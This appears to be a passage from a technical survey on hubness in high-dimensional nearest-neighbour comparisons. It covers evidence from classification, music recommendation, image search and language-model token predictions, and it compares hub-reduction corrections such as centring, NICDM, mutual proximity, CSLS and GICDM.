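Radovanović and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbours. If points fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, the number of points within a distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^d$. When $d$ is large, a slightly larger radius takes in many more points, so the nearest neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance. With $r_j$ as the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one point is

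$$\hat{d} = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log(r_k/r_j)}$$

which is large when the ratios are close to 1. A few of the data sets show how far this number can be from the number of columns:

| Data set | Columns | Intrinsic dimension | Skewness of $N_{10}$ | Skewness after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery patients (haberman) | 3 | 2.9 | 0.09 | −0.32 |
| Handwritten digits (mfeat-factors) | 216 | 8.5 | 0.83 | 5.49 |
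| Ovarian cancer samples | 15,154 | 9.6 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Film reviews | 11,885 | 55 | 8.80 | 7.25 |
| Newsgroup posts | 7,827 | 3,226 | 1.98 | 1.77 |

The cancer data have 15,154 columns but vary in only about ten dimensions, and their hubs are mild. The newsgroup posts are an exception to the trend because they have by far the highest intrinsic dimension in the table but a skewness below 2.

The last column of the table comes from a shuffling test. Radovanović and colleagues randomly reassigned the values within each data column among the points. This preserves each column's distribution but removes the relations between columns, which raises the intrinsic dimension to the full number of columns. Skewness rose considerably in most of the high-dimensional data sets even though the number of columns stayed the same, so that number alone does not determine hubness. Skewness fell for the film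 reviews and the newsgroup posts, so the real combinations of words in those texts seem to add to the hubs.

A shuffled data set is therefore a poor null model for deciding which hubs are geometric, because shuffling destroys the content but also changes the geometry by raising the data's intrinsic dimension. An auditor who shuffled a set of vectors' coordinates and found stronger hubs than before could wrongly conclude that geometry explains all of the original hubs.

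Some of the 0.80 correlation between hubness and intrinsic dimension could come from hubs raising the estimate of intrinsic dimension. If a few points are the nearest neighbours of thousands of others, at almost equal distances, the ratios in the formula are close to 1 and the estimate comes out too high. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) demonstrates this for the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. For Pythia-12B, the estimate fell from 122 to 17 when the shortest tenth of the vectors were removed.

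Like the shuffling test, another experiment by Radovanović and colleagues doesn't rely on this estimate. They used principal component analysis, which replaces the columns with fewer combined ones that preserve as much variation as possible. In three real data sets, skewness stayed roughly constant until only a small percentage of the dimensions remained, then dropped suddenly. In uniform random data, where every dimension matters, it fell steadily from the start.

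In data with clusters, hubs tend to lie near the centre of a cluster, not necessarily near the overall mean. In the handwritten digits, the rank correlation between $N_{10}$ and distance from the overall mean is −0.11, but with distance from the nearest cluster centre it is −0.69. Distance from the nearest cluster centre gives the stronger correlation in 48 of the 50 data sets. Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made this correlation strongest, which favours the cluster centres, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one for the digits.

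### Hubs with the wrong labels

When the points have class labels, a researcher can check whether hubs are good neighbours. Radovanović and colleagues split each point's k-occurrence into two parts,

$$N_k(x) = GN_k(x) + BN_k(x)$$

where $GN_k$ counts the lists of points with the same label as $x$ and $BN_k$ counts the lists of points with a different label. A "bad" hub is a point with a high $BN_k$.

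High dimension does not increase the total number of such mismatches. Across the 50 data sets, the share of neighbour relations with disagreeing labels had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with intrinsic dimension and −0.08 with skewness, but 0.85 with a measure of how often points of different classes fall into the same cluster. However, in data sets with higher intrinsic dimension, $BN_{10}$ follows $N_{10}$ more closely, so the mismatches are more concentrated on the hubs.

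Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, compared hubs with other points in nine data sets that had a skewness above 2. They counted a point as a hub if it appeared on more than 25 lists of five neighbours. On average, 46% of the hubs' appearances were on lists of points with a different label, compared with 29% for points that were neither hubs nor antihubs. The hubs' percentage was higher in all nine data sets, by 1.5 percentage points for DNA sequences and up to 37 for a collection of Twitter data.

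Whether a bad hub does harm also depends on the method that uses it. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a point the most common label among its neighbours, so a bad hub contributes the wrong label for many points. Radovanović and colleagues improved this classifier by giving bad hubs less weight. For support vector machines, which learn a boundary between classes, removing bad hubs reduced accuracy more than removing random points, because many bad hubs lie near the boundary and help to locate it.

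### Hubs in recommendation and search

FM4 Soundpark, an Austrian public radio station's website, lets musicians upload songs and shows listeners the five songs most similar to the one playing. Schnitzer and colleagues examined its recommendations for 11,229 songs, which a program compared by timbre and rhythm. One song appeared on 242 recommendation lists, 48 times the average. Only 72.6% of the songs were reachable through the lists, and the other 3,000 or so appeared on none. Extending the lists to ten songs raised the reachable share to 81.9%, but the largest hub then appeared on 416 lists.

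For comparison, they also generated random recommendations. With these, the largest hub appeared on 17 lists and 99.4% of the songs were reachable, but the genre labels of recommended songs overlapped much less with those of the song playing (28.5% on average, against 48.2%). An even distribution of neighbours therefore doesn't show that the neighbours are good matches.

Similar hubs appear in search across text and images. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, represents images and captions as vectors in one space, so a program can find images for a caption by looking for the nearest vectors. In *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often each image was among the 15 nearest to a caption. The images with the highest counts were mostly irrelevant to the captions that retrieved them, and relevant images mostly had lower counts. But they judged relevance partly by the similarity of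 the images' original captions under CLIP's text encoder, so the test is not fully independent of CLIP.

Hubs can help a search find the right answers even when they are irrelevant answers themselves. Fast search programs often move through a graph of vectors from neighbour to neighbour towards the query. A popular method, HNSW, adds coarser layers to this graph for long jumps. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025) removed these layers on high-dimensional benchmarks and found essentially the same speed and accuracy. They suggest that hubs already provide fast routes between distant regions. With Euclidean distance, search visits became more concentrated on a few points as dimension rose, but with cosine distance there was no dramatic skew even in 1,536 dimensions. A node in such a graph may be visited often because of its position in the space rather than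 what it represents.

### Hubs among predicted tokens

A language model performs its own large-scale comparison of vectors each time it predicts a token. It summarizes the preceding text as a context vector $f(x)$ and compares this with a vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The token vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns the inner products into probabilities:

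$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Nielsen and colleagues treat $1-p(y\mid x)$ as a distance, which they call probability distance. A token's $N_{10}$ is then the number of contexts in which it is among the ten most probable next tokens.

They tested five models with roughly seven to eight billion parameters each. The text came from Pile10k (a varied sample of Pythia's training data), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and Bookcorpus (books). From each corpus they took 50,000 contexts of 20 words, starting at random places, and counted a token as a hub if its $N_{10}$ was at least 100. The results for Pile10k were:

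| Model | Vocabulary size (approximate) | Skewness of $N_{10}$ | Hubs | Largest $N_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 42.3 | 527 | 12,376 |
| OLMo-7B | 50,000 | 50.2 | 519 | 11,795 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,000 | 53.0 | 540 | 11,715 |
| OPT-6.7B | 50,000 | 53.3 | 536 | 12,335 |
| Llama-3-8B | 128,000 | 86.9 | 501 | 15,174 |

Skewness was above 40 for every model on every corpus. Pythia's 540 hubs had an average $N_{10}$ of 598, so about 1% of the vocabulary filled 65% of the 500,000 places in the lists. *GICDM* describes a measure that is easier to interpret than skewness, the average number of appearances for the top 1% of points divided by the average for all points. This ratio is a little over 60 for Pythia's predictions.

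When a few counts are so large that the rest hardly matter, skewness grows with the square root of the number of candidates, even if every added candidate has a count of zero. Scaling Pythia's skewness of 53.0 in this way, using only vocabulary size, gives about 42 for Mistral and 85 for Llama, very close to the measured values. Llama's higher skewness therefore does not show that its predictions are more concentrated. Skewness could also differ between two SAE dictionaries just because their widths differ.

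The top hubs are the common words and punctuation marks mentioned earlier, along with the line break. To test the link with frequency, Nielsen and colleagues compared the k-occurrences of the hubs with how often the same tokens appear in text. When the frequencies came from the same corpus as the contexts, the rank correlation was at least 0.63 for every model. For Pythia, they also tried the other corpora and the full training data:

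| Contexts from | Frequency in Pile10k | Frequency in WikiText-103 | Frequency in Bookcorpus | Frequency in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile10k | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Bookcorpus | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The matching corpus gives the highest correlation in each row, which Nielsen and colleagues take as evidence that the model adapts its hubs to the kind of text. The drop from 0.71 to 0.25 probably exaggerates this adaptation, because Bookcorpus is entirely in lower case and capitalized tokens such as "The" therefore have a frequency of zero. Frequencies in Pythia's training data correlate almost as strongly as those in the matching corpus. Most of the correlation could therefore reflect which tokens are common in general, with a smaller adjustment to the particular text. OLMo shows a larger adjustment. On Pile10k contexts,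 its correlation is 0.74 for the matching corpus and 0.66 for its training data.

Hub predictions were also more accurate than other predictions for all five models on all three corpora, by 5 to 11 percentage points. On Pile10k, Pythia's most probable token was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not. Pythia's overall accuracy was 37%, so its first choice was a hub in roughly four out of five contexts. These results show that hubs aren't in the lists by mistake, but not that being a hub makes a prediction better, since places where a comma or "the" comes next may be easier to predict.

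### What the theorem on probability distance establishes

Nielsen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why these are not nuisance hubs. Their proof compares the variance of probability distances with their squared mean. For a vocabulary of $v$ tokens, the probabilities in any context add up to 1, so the average probability distance is always $1-1/v$. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{v}\sum_{j=1}^{v}\Big(p(y_j\mid x)-\frac{1}{v}\Big)^2\right]$$

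The sum measures how far the model's prediction is from giving every token the same probability. Unless the predictions approach that uniform distribution in every context, the variance does not go to zero, however many dimensions the vectors have, so probability distances do not concentrate. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that any hubs in the predictions cannot be nuisance hubs caused by concentration.

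The proof is sound, but it shows less about hubs than it may seem to. Ranking tokens by probability gives the same order as ranking them by inner product, so the softmax can change how widely the distances spread without changing any neighbour list. Any hubs that geometry produced among the inner products would remain hubs after the softmax.

The spread is also small in practice. The sum in the formula is always below 1, so the standard deviation is below $1/\sqrt{v}$. With 50,000 tokens, that is at most 0.45% of the mean, less than the 0.7% for distances from the origin in 10,000-dimensional normal data. In any given context, nearly all tokens have a probability close to zero, so their distance is close to 1. The lists are informative because the few tokens at the top often have a substantial probability. The main evidence that these hubs are meaningful is therefore the frequency and accuracy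 results.

A meaningful hub can even have the same geometry as a nuisance hub, with both aligned with a shared mean. A model can keep "the" probable in most contexts by giving the context vectors a shared component and aligning the vector for "the" with it. There is evidence for a mechanism of this kind. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with extreme values on most inputs, and concludes that many models use them to favour frequent tokens. In that case, the shared component exists because training rewarded it, which one could not tell from the geometry alone.

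### Comparing contexts with contexts

Researchers often compare vectors in ways that the model itself does not, such as looking for contexts with similar vectors. Nielsen and colleagues measured Euclidean distances between contexts for the same five models and three corpora, using the last-layer vector at the end of each context. Skewness ranged from 3.2 for OLMo on WikiText-103 to 43.3 for Mistral on Pile10k. In every case there was a gap between zero and the smallest distance, as expected from concentration, though the distances varied more than in simulated normal data. For Pythia on Bookcorpus, all distances were above 15 and only two were below 20.

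Nielsen and colleagues read examples to judge whether the hubs were meaningful. One of Pythia's hubs is a fragment of a citation about packing objects into bins. It appears among the neighbours of a passage about land that went to a church and a passage about a former student in Brazil. They conclude that such hubs are nuisance hubs.

A few examples are weak evidence for this, and topic may be the wrong thing to look for. The model uses the last-layer vector to predict the next token, so two contexts on different subjects can be close because similar tokens are likely to follow. A third passage with the same hub among its neighbours also breaks off mid-citation. Comparing the models' predictions for hubs and their neighbours would be a better test.

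Using the softmax of inner products between contexts produced more extreme hubs. For OPT and Llama, the same nine contexts appeared on nearly all of the 50,000 lists. The softmax assigned each context a probability near 1 for itself and near 0 for every other context. The software probably filled the other nine places on each list with whichever numerically tied contexts it sorted first, which would make these hubs an artefact of sorting.

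### Comparing tokens with tokens

Comparing the rows of the unembedding matrix with one another produced some of the strongest hubs in the study:

| Model | Do distances reach down to zero? | Skewness, Euclidean | Skewness, rows scaled to length one | Correlation of Euclidean hubs with frequency in Pile10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | No | 28.1 | 15.6 | −0.20 |
| OPT | No | 133.8 | 187.7 | 0.00 |
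| OLMo | Yes | 48.5 | 2.9 | −0.22 |
| Mistral | Yes | 55.7 | 48.5 | −0.45 |
| Llama | Yes | 120.0 | 51.8 | −0.22 |

The hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces, padding symbols and made-up placeholder words, but for OLMo they were fragments of ordinary words. None of the five models showed a positive correlation with frequency in Pile10k. The distances for OLMo, Mistral and Llama showed no sign of concentration, yet these models had strong hubs. Nielsen and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

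Quemy offers a likely explanation for part of this, although he measured input vectors rather than unembedding vectors. Suppose most rows have length $\rho$ and are roughly at right angles to one another. Two of them are then about $1.41\rho$ apart, but a very short row lies near the origin and so is only about $\rho$ from each of them. An ordinary row is therefore closer to the short row than to most other ordinary rows, whatever the short row's token means. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the rows contained the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the others.

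Quemy tested this mechanism by removing rows and putting some back. For GLM-4.7, the estimate of intrinsic dimension was 71 with all rows, 77 without a random tenth and 18 without the shortest tenth. Returning a random quarter of the short rows raised the estimate from 18 to 78. In Gemma-4, where all rows have the same length, removing the shortest tenth made no difference. These experiments manipulate the suspected cause directly instead of only correlating hubness with row length.

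Row length fits the OLMo results well, since scaling the model's unembedding vectors to length one reduced the number of hubs from 182 to 2. Row length cannot explain the OPT results, because OPT's skewness rose after scaling. Rows that point in the same direction may be responsible. Quemy found 485 near-zero rows in GLM-4.7 that all point the same way, so after scaling they become a single point and fill the neighbour lists of nearby tokens. Nearly identical rows could also explain how distances reach zero while hubs remain.

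### Skewness and outside variables

No cutoff on skewness would separate the meaningful hubs in these results from the nuisance hubs. Pythia's predictions on Pile10k have a skewness of 53, and their hubs are sensible guesses. OPT's unembedding vectors have a skewness of 134, and their hubs are junk. OLMo's context hubs also appear to be a nuisance, with a skewness below 4.

The same problem appears within a single model. Nielsen and colleagues repeated the prediction experiment on versions of Pythia saved at different stages of training. On Bookcorpus, skewness hardly changed between step 512 (54.6) and the end of training at step 143,000 (52.7), but the correlation between hubs and token frequency rose from 0.39 to 0.72.

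Token frequency was informative because Nielsen and colleagues could count it without using the distances that produced the hubs. Class labels and song genres have the same advantage. But a correlation with such a variable does not establish a cause. Nielsen and colleagues did not retrain a model with changed token frequencies, and they acknowledge that a causal account of the prediction hubs is missing. They also calculated the correlations only among tokens that were hubs, so the correlations do not measure how often a frequent token fails to become one.

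The absence of a correlation is harder to interpret, because a hub unrelated to frequency may be related to something nobody measured. The junk hubs among the token vectors are separate evidence for the nuisance interpretation. No comparable variable was available for the context vectors, where the interpretation is based on reading examples and on the gap in the distances.

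## Experiments on corrections for hubs

Fields that depend on nearest neighbours, such as music recommendation and image search, have developed many ways to weaken hubs. Each method recalculates similarities based on an assumption about what causes hubs. Researchers have judged the results by how evenly points appear in neighbour lists, how often a search finds the right item, and how well neighbours predict a class label. These measures often give conflicting results, and none of them directly shows whether a hub is really similar to the points that list it as a neighbour.

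### Removing a shared mean and unequal lengths

Centring subtracts the mean of the data, $c$, from every vector before taking inner products:

$$s_{\text{cent}}(x,y) = \langle x-c,\; y-c\rangle$$

No point then has an average advantage. For Euclidean distances, the subtraction that Hara and colleagues tested on normally distributed points is called DisSim Global:

$$\|x-y\|^2-\|x-c\|^2-\|y-c\|^2 = -2\,\langle x-c,\; y-c\rangle$$

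The right-hand side shows that this gives the same neighbour lists as centring.

A single mean is not enough for data with clusters, where hubs lie near the centre of their own cluster. Localized centring instead lowers the score of each candidate $x$ by its similarity to $c_k(x)$, the mean of its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$s_{\text{local}}(x,y) = \langle x,y\rangle - \langle x, c_k(x)\rangle^{\gamma}$$

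The exponent $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. DisSim Local applies the same idea to distances, replacing $c$ in the DisSim Global formula with $c_k(x)$ and $c_k(y)$.

Length normalization, $x \mapsto x/\|x\|$, removes hubs caused by short vectors. It has no effect on decoder directions, which already have length one. Nielsen and Hansen's variant, f-norm, first replaces the values in each coordinate with random draws from a standard normal distribution, keeping their rank order. This centres the coordinates and gives them equal spread.

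When queries and candidates come from different sets, their relative spread also matters. For normal data with standard deviation $s$ for the candidates and $t$ for the queries, the length term accounts for $s^2/(s^2+2t^2)$ of the ranking variance. This share is one third when the spreads are equal, one ninth when the candidates have half the spread of the queries, and two thirds when the candidates have twice the spread. Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification*, use relative spread to decide which set to transform. Regression shrinks the vectors it maps, so mapping the queries towards the candidates would promote hubs. They therefore map the labelled candidates towards the queries.

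### Rescaling each point's distances

Local scaling judges a distance relative to how close each of the two points is to its own neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LS}(x,y) = 1-e^{-d_{x,y}^2/(\sigma_x\sigma_y)}$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A close relative, the non-iterative contextual dissimilarity measure (NICDM), uses the mean distance $\mu_x$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

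$$\mathrm{NICDM}(x,y) = \frac{d_{x,y}}{\sqrt{\mu_x\mu_y}}$$

A hub is close to many points, so its $\mu$ tends to be small and the division makes its distances larger. The iterative version, ICDM, repeats the step until all points have the same mean distance to their neighbours. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an image search in which a correction from this family reduced the most frequent image's appearances in the top ten from 1,062 to 54.

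Mutual proximity is the probability that two points find each other close. If $X$ is the distance from $x$ to a random point and $Y$ the distance from $y$ to the same point, then

$$\mathrm{MP}(x,y) = P\big(X > d_{x,y} \ \text{and}\ Y > d_{x,y}\big)$$

In practice, a program counts the points that are farther from both $x$ and $y$ than the two are from each other. A faster version treats being farther from $x$ and being farther from $y$ as independent and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose 99.9% of points are farther from a query than a hub is, but only 60% are farther from the hub than the query is. The hub scores about 0.60, so it ranks below a candidate with 99% in both directions, which scores 0.98.

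### CSLS, inverted softmax and fixed capacity

Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) began as a method for matching words between languages. It works on similarities between a query $q$ and a candidate $c$:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(q,c) = 2\,s(q,c) - r(q) - r(c)$$

The term $r(q)$ is the query's average similarity to its $k$ most similar candidates, and $r(c)$ is the candidate's average similarity to its $k$ most similar queries. Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.50 with a hub and 0.46 with the right match:

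| Candidate | Cosine with query | $r(q)$ | $r(c)$ | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 − 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.15 |
| Right match | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.92 − 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.27 |

The correction reverses the order because the hub's lead, doubled to 0.08, is smaller than the 0.20 difference between the candidates' means. The query's own mean is the same in both rows, so it does not affect the ranking.

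In this calculation, CSLS would have moved the hub to second place even if the hub had been the right answer, and popular because it was right for many queries. The main objection to all corrections that penalize popularity is that they use only the similarities, so they demote meaningful hubs along with nuisance hubs. For example, if they were applied to a language model's next-token predictions, they would favour rare tokens over "the" and the comma.

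The inverted softmax divides by a sum over queries, where an ordinary softmax would sum over candidates:

$$\mathrm{IS}(q,c) = \frac{e^{\beta s(q,c)}}{\sum_{q'} e^{\beta s(q',c)}}$$

A candidate similar to many queries has a large denominator and so a low score. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how much the largest similarities dominate the sum.

Fixed-capacity methods limit how many queries each candidate can serve. One-to-one assignment is the strictest form. Sinkhorn normalization is a softer one, which computes

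$$P_{qc} = u_q\, e^{s(q,c)/\tau}\, v_c$$

and adjusts the factors $u_q$ and $v_c$ in turn until every query has the same total and every candidate has the same total. Optimal-transport matching of latents, covered in the next section, uses constraints of this kind. For Pythia's predictions, equal totals would mean that every token in the vocabulary had the same average probability.

Equal popularity is a reasonable assumption in a typical image-search benchmark, where each image is the right answer to only a few captions. We have no similar reason to expect latents to be equally popular, so a correction's success in image search is weak evidence that it would improve a graph of features.

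Exempting links that both sides support partly answers the objection. *SATTC* (Huang and Zhu, 2026) matches recordings of brain activity to the images people were viewing. Its method lowers the scores of popular images but protects pairs in which each item is at or near the top of the other's ranking. Together with several other steps, this improved top-one accuracy over CSLS without reducing top-five accuracy. A meaningful hub could still lose most of its links under this rule, because only a few of its many neighbours can be near the top of its own ranking.

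### The same hub under different corrections

The invented dictionary from the theory section shows how much the choice of correction matters. It has 16,384 latents, which all have a cosine of 0.2 with the mean direction except one at 0.5. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected number of top-ten lists for the exceptional latent is:

| Correction | Expected number of lists |
|---|---|
| None | About 6,500 |
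| CSLS, $k=10$ | About 700 |
| NICDM, $k=10$ | About 650 |
| Mutual proximity, independent version | About 20 |
| ICDM, $k=10$ | About 10 |
| Centring, then scaling to length one | About 5 |

CSLS leaves a hub with 70 times the average number of links because it removes only part of the hub's advantage. For a given query, ranking by $2s(q,c)-r(c)$ is the same as ranking by $s(q,c)-r(c)/2$, so CSLS subtracts only half of the difference between the candidates' neighbourhood means, $r(c)$. The square root in NICDM has a similar effect, and ICDM's repeated passes remove the rest. A hub that remains after CSLS could therefore still be purely geometric.

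Centring works here because the dictionary's only structure is a shared mean. But it would give the same result if the mean direction represented something real that the latents had in common, and it would then have deleted a true relationship.

### Classification trials

Schnitzer and colleagues tested NICDM and mutual proximity on 30 data sets, predicting each point's label from its nearest neighbours. The average skewness of $N_5$ fell from 2.5 to 0.94 with NICDM and 0.29 with mutual proximity. Results for four of the data sets, with five neighbours, show how loosely this was tied to accuracy:

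| Data set | Skewness: original | NICDM | MP | Accuracy: original | NICDM | MP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (mfeat-factors) | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| DNA sequences (splice) | 4.55 | 1.51 | 0.48 | 69.4% | 79.3% | 77.2% |
| Chemical compounds (dorothea) | 12.91 | 11.72 | 1.66 | 90.2% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| Twitter data | 14.63 | 2.94 | 1.79 | 26.6% | 53.0% | 50.8% |

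For the chemical compounds, NICDM left most of the skewness in place but improved accuracy as much as mutual proximity did. Accuracy changed significantly in 34 of the 52 comparisons on the 13 data sets with a skewness above 1.4, but in only 3 of the 68 comparisons on the other 17. Every significant change was an improvement, so the corrections did little harm where there were few hubs.

The links to hubs also became more accurate. In the nine data sets with a skewness above 2, 46% of hubs' appearances had been on the lists of points with a different label, and either method reduced this share to about 35%. For ordinary points, the share fell only from 29% to 28%. Antihubs returned to the lists, and 35% to 37% of their appearances were on the lists of points with a different label.

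Schnitzer and colleagues also tested the corrections on 100 randomly generated sets of 1,000 uniform points in 50 dimensions. The corrections weakened the hubs, but on average the former hubs still always appeared in more nearest-neighbor lists than the former antihubs. Meaningful hubs would probably keep some of this advantage too, which limits the damage to them. However, keeping the advantage does not show that a hub is meaningful, because every hub in this test was geometric.

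On the FM4 Soundpark music site, mutual proximity reduced the number of recommendation lists containing the largest hub from 242 to 70 and raised the share of reachable songs from 72.6% to 86.2%. It also improved the genre match of recommended songs.

Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, compared twelve methods on 50 data sets, chosen mainly for their strong hubs. They split each data set into ten parts, tuned each method on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every part. They tuned the corrections to minimize skewness rather than maximize accuracy, so an improvement in accuracy was not simply a result of the tuning.

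Scaling methods and methods that flatten density, such as DisSim, consistently improved both skewness and accuracy, while centring did so only in specific settings. *Centering versus Scaling for Hubness Reduction* (Feldbauer and Flexer, 2016), a smaller trial, also found mixed results for centring. DisSim Global ranks neighbours in the same order as centring, so the good results for flattening density probably come mostly from DisSim Local, which accounts for clusters.

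### Sentence embeddings

Nielsen and Hansen tested f-norm and mutual proximity on sentence embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of short texts. They trained 540 versions of Sentence-BERT, a model that produces such vectors, and also used four publicly available models. The task was to predict a text's topic from its nearest neighbours. For one of the public models, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, on a collection of newsgroup posts, the results were:

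| Correction | Skewness of $N_{10}$ | Robin Hood score | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.45 | 0.35 | 32.4% |
| f-norm | 2.22 | 0.33 | 32.4% |
| Mutual proximity | 16.24 | 0.28 | 30.2% |
| Both | 1.88 | 0.29 | 30.0% |

f-norm removed most of the skewness without improving classification, while mutual proximity increased the skewness and reduced the error. The other three public models showed nearly the same pattern. Anyone who had chosen a correction by skewness alone would have preferred the one that made no difference to the task.

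Nielsen and Hansen traced the remaining skewness to 268 texts that were empty or contained only spaces. In one model, ten of these texts had a k-occurrence above 100 and 252 had zero. After mutual proximity, there were still ten above 100, probably because the empty texts have identical vectors and the software fills their lists of ten nearest neighbors with the same ten texts each time. Rescaling distances cannot separate identical points, but f-norm can because it assigns different ranks to tied values. With both corrections, every empty text had a k-occurrence between 4 and 17.

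Across all their models and data sets, the combined correction reduced the error whenever the original skewness was above 3. With a skewness near 2, the public models gained almost nothing. Nielsen and Hansen suggest that at such low skewness, changing the vectors harms what the model has learned more than the hubs did. They also caution that f-norm reduces the influence of a few coordinates that dominate the distances, so some of the improvement may not come from removing hubs.

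### Evaluating generated images

*GICDM* applies hub corrections to the evaluation of generative models, such as image generators. Some common measures count a generated image as realistic if it is close enough to a real one, and a real image as covered if a generated one is near it. If a generated image is a hub, it can appear to cover many real images it does not resemble.

The study first compared existing corrections on 17 combinations of a data set and an encoder, a model that turns images or sound into vectors. These are the averages:

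| Correction | Top 1% of points, appearances relative to average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Scaling to length one | 6.0 | 12% |
| Mutual proximity (normal distribution) | 4.5 | 8% |
| Local scaling | 4.1 | 5% |
| DisSim Local | 3.3 | 1% |
| CSLS | 3.2 | 4% |
| NICDM | 3.1 | 3% |
| ICDM | 1.7 | 0% |

ICDM was best in all 17 cases, although earlier researchers had dismissed the extra passes as not worth the computation. The comparison somewhat favours methods with a neighbourhood size, because the researchers chose the size that gave the lowest value in the first column. It also measures only evenness. Data without hubs would score slightly above 2, so ICDM's 1.7 is more even than chance would produce. ICDM may have removed some real differences in popularity along with the geometric ones.

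The new method, GICDM, calculates ICDM's scaling factors from the real images alone, then gives each generated image a factor based on its real neighbours. By itself, this step can make distant images that don't belong with the real ones appear to be at a normal distance from their neighbours. GICDM therefore rejects a generated image if its factor differs from those of its neighbours by more than is usual for real images. It applies this test at two neighbourhood sizes, since a misplaced image can pass at one size by chance.

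With GICDM, the best measure of realism passed 23 of the 30 tests in a synthetic benchmark, up from 18. The study also compared this measure with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. With vectors from DINOv3, an image encoder, GICDM raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.67 to 0.82 on ImageNet, two standard image collections. On a collection of faces, the correlations were not significant. Because human judgments do not depend on the distances between vectors, closer agreement with them is better evidence of an improvement than a fall in hubness is.

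### CSLS in image search

*MINER* (Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues, 2026) tested CSLS on image search, using captions that each name a small object in a crowded scene. With 3,248 images, CSLS alone raised the share of captions whose first result was correct from 29.1% to 34.9% for CLIP and from 47.1% to 50.3% for SigLIP 2, a newer model from Google.

Despite these gains, the hubs shrank only modestly. For SigLIP 2, in a version of the search that also compared parts of each image, skewness fell from 2.35 to 1.80, and the largest hub appeared on 182 lists instead of 212. The share of images that appeared on no list fell from 1.6% to 0.4%. CSLS seems to have helped by changing many close decisions rather than by eliminating the largest hubs.

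The benefit also depended on the collection. When Alquwayfili and colleagues added unrelated images until there were 11,232, SigLIP 2's gain from CSLS shrank from 3.2 percentage points to zero. CLIP still gained 4 points with 8,862 images.

### Neighbourhood size and reference set

In the same experiments, CSLS gave similar results for values of $k$ from 5 to 20, but $k=1$ was about one percentage point worse. This is probably because the query most similar to the right match is often the one being answered. In the worked example, $r(c)$ for the right match would then rise from 0.25 to 0.46, which alone would lower its corrected score by 0.21.

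At the other extreme, $k$ can equal the number of queries. The mean $r(c)$ is then the candidate's inner product with the average query, and CSLS subtracts half as much of this as centring does. Huang and Zhu argue that any single $k$ can penalize dense hubs too little and rare correct matches too much, so they set a separate $k$ for each query and candidate according to the local density.

Other methods are more sensitive to their settings. QBNorm, a form of inverted softmax that uses a bank of example queries, raised CLIP's accuracy on a standard image collection from 36.3% to 38.2% at its best $\beta$, but lowered it to 13.1% at the original default. CSLS reached 42.7% without tuning. Changing the temperature $\tau$ in Sinkhorn normalization shifted accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. The only Sinkhorn setting that beat CSLS on both test collections used only one round of adjustment,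 which is not enough to make the totals equal.

The correction also depends on which points the averages include. In the worked example, the right match ranks first only if the hub's neighbourhood mean is above 0.33. With a different set of queries, the mean could be 0.30, and the hub would stay first. Removing inactive latents from a dictionary, or adding latents from another layer, could likewise change corrected links without changing any direction.

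However, a representative reference set can be enough. Alquwayfili and colleagues gained 2.65 percentage points when they calculated the candidates' means from separate queries, compared with 2.80 when they used the test queries.

### Computing cost

Exact corrections usually start from the distances between all pairs of points. For the 425,984 latents in the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, that is about 181 billion distances, or 726 gigabytes at four bytes each. A single layer's 16,384 latents need only about one gigabyte, so memory becomes a problem mainly when an auditor compares latents across layers or uses much wider dictionaries.

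The methods also differ in speed. On 10,000 points with the distances already calculated, Feldbauer and Flexer's program took 3 seconds for NICDM, 8 seconds for mutual proximity with independent normal distributions, and 1,382 seconds for mutual proximity with the exact count. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes the classical scaling methods as impractical for large data sets and discusses CSLS and inverted softmax as alternatives.

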